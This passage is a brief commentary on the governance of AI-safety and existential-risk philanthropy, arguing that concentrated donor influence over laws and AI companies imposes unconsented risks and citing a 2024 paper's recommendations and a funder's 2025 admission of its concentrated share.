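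The disagreement is narrower when a grant only produces knowledge. A donor who pays to study mirror bacteria leaves everyone free to ignore the results. But when donors help write laws or found AI companies, they impose risks and costs on people who never agreed to them. The later version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) recommends that researchers state their moral assumptions, study extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable, and let a wider public judge their proposals.

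Coefficient acknowledged part of the problem in October 2025, when it wrote that it held a "concentrated share" of donations for AI safety and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. More donors would help only if they made their own decisions. If Anthropic's newly rich employees gave their money to Coefficient to distribute, almost the same people would still decide what gets funded.
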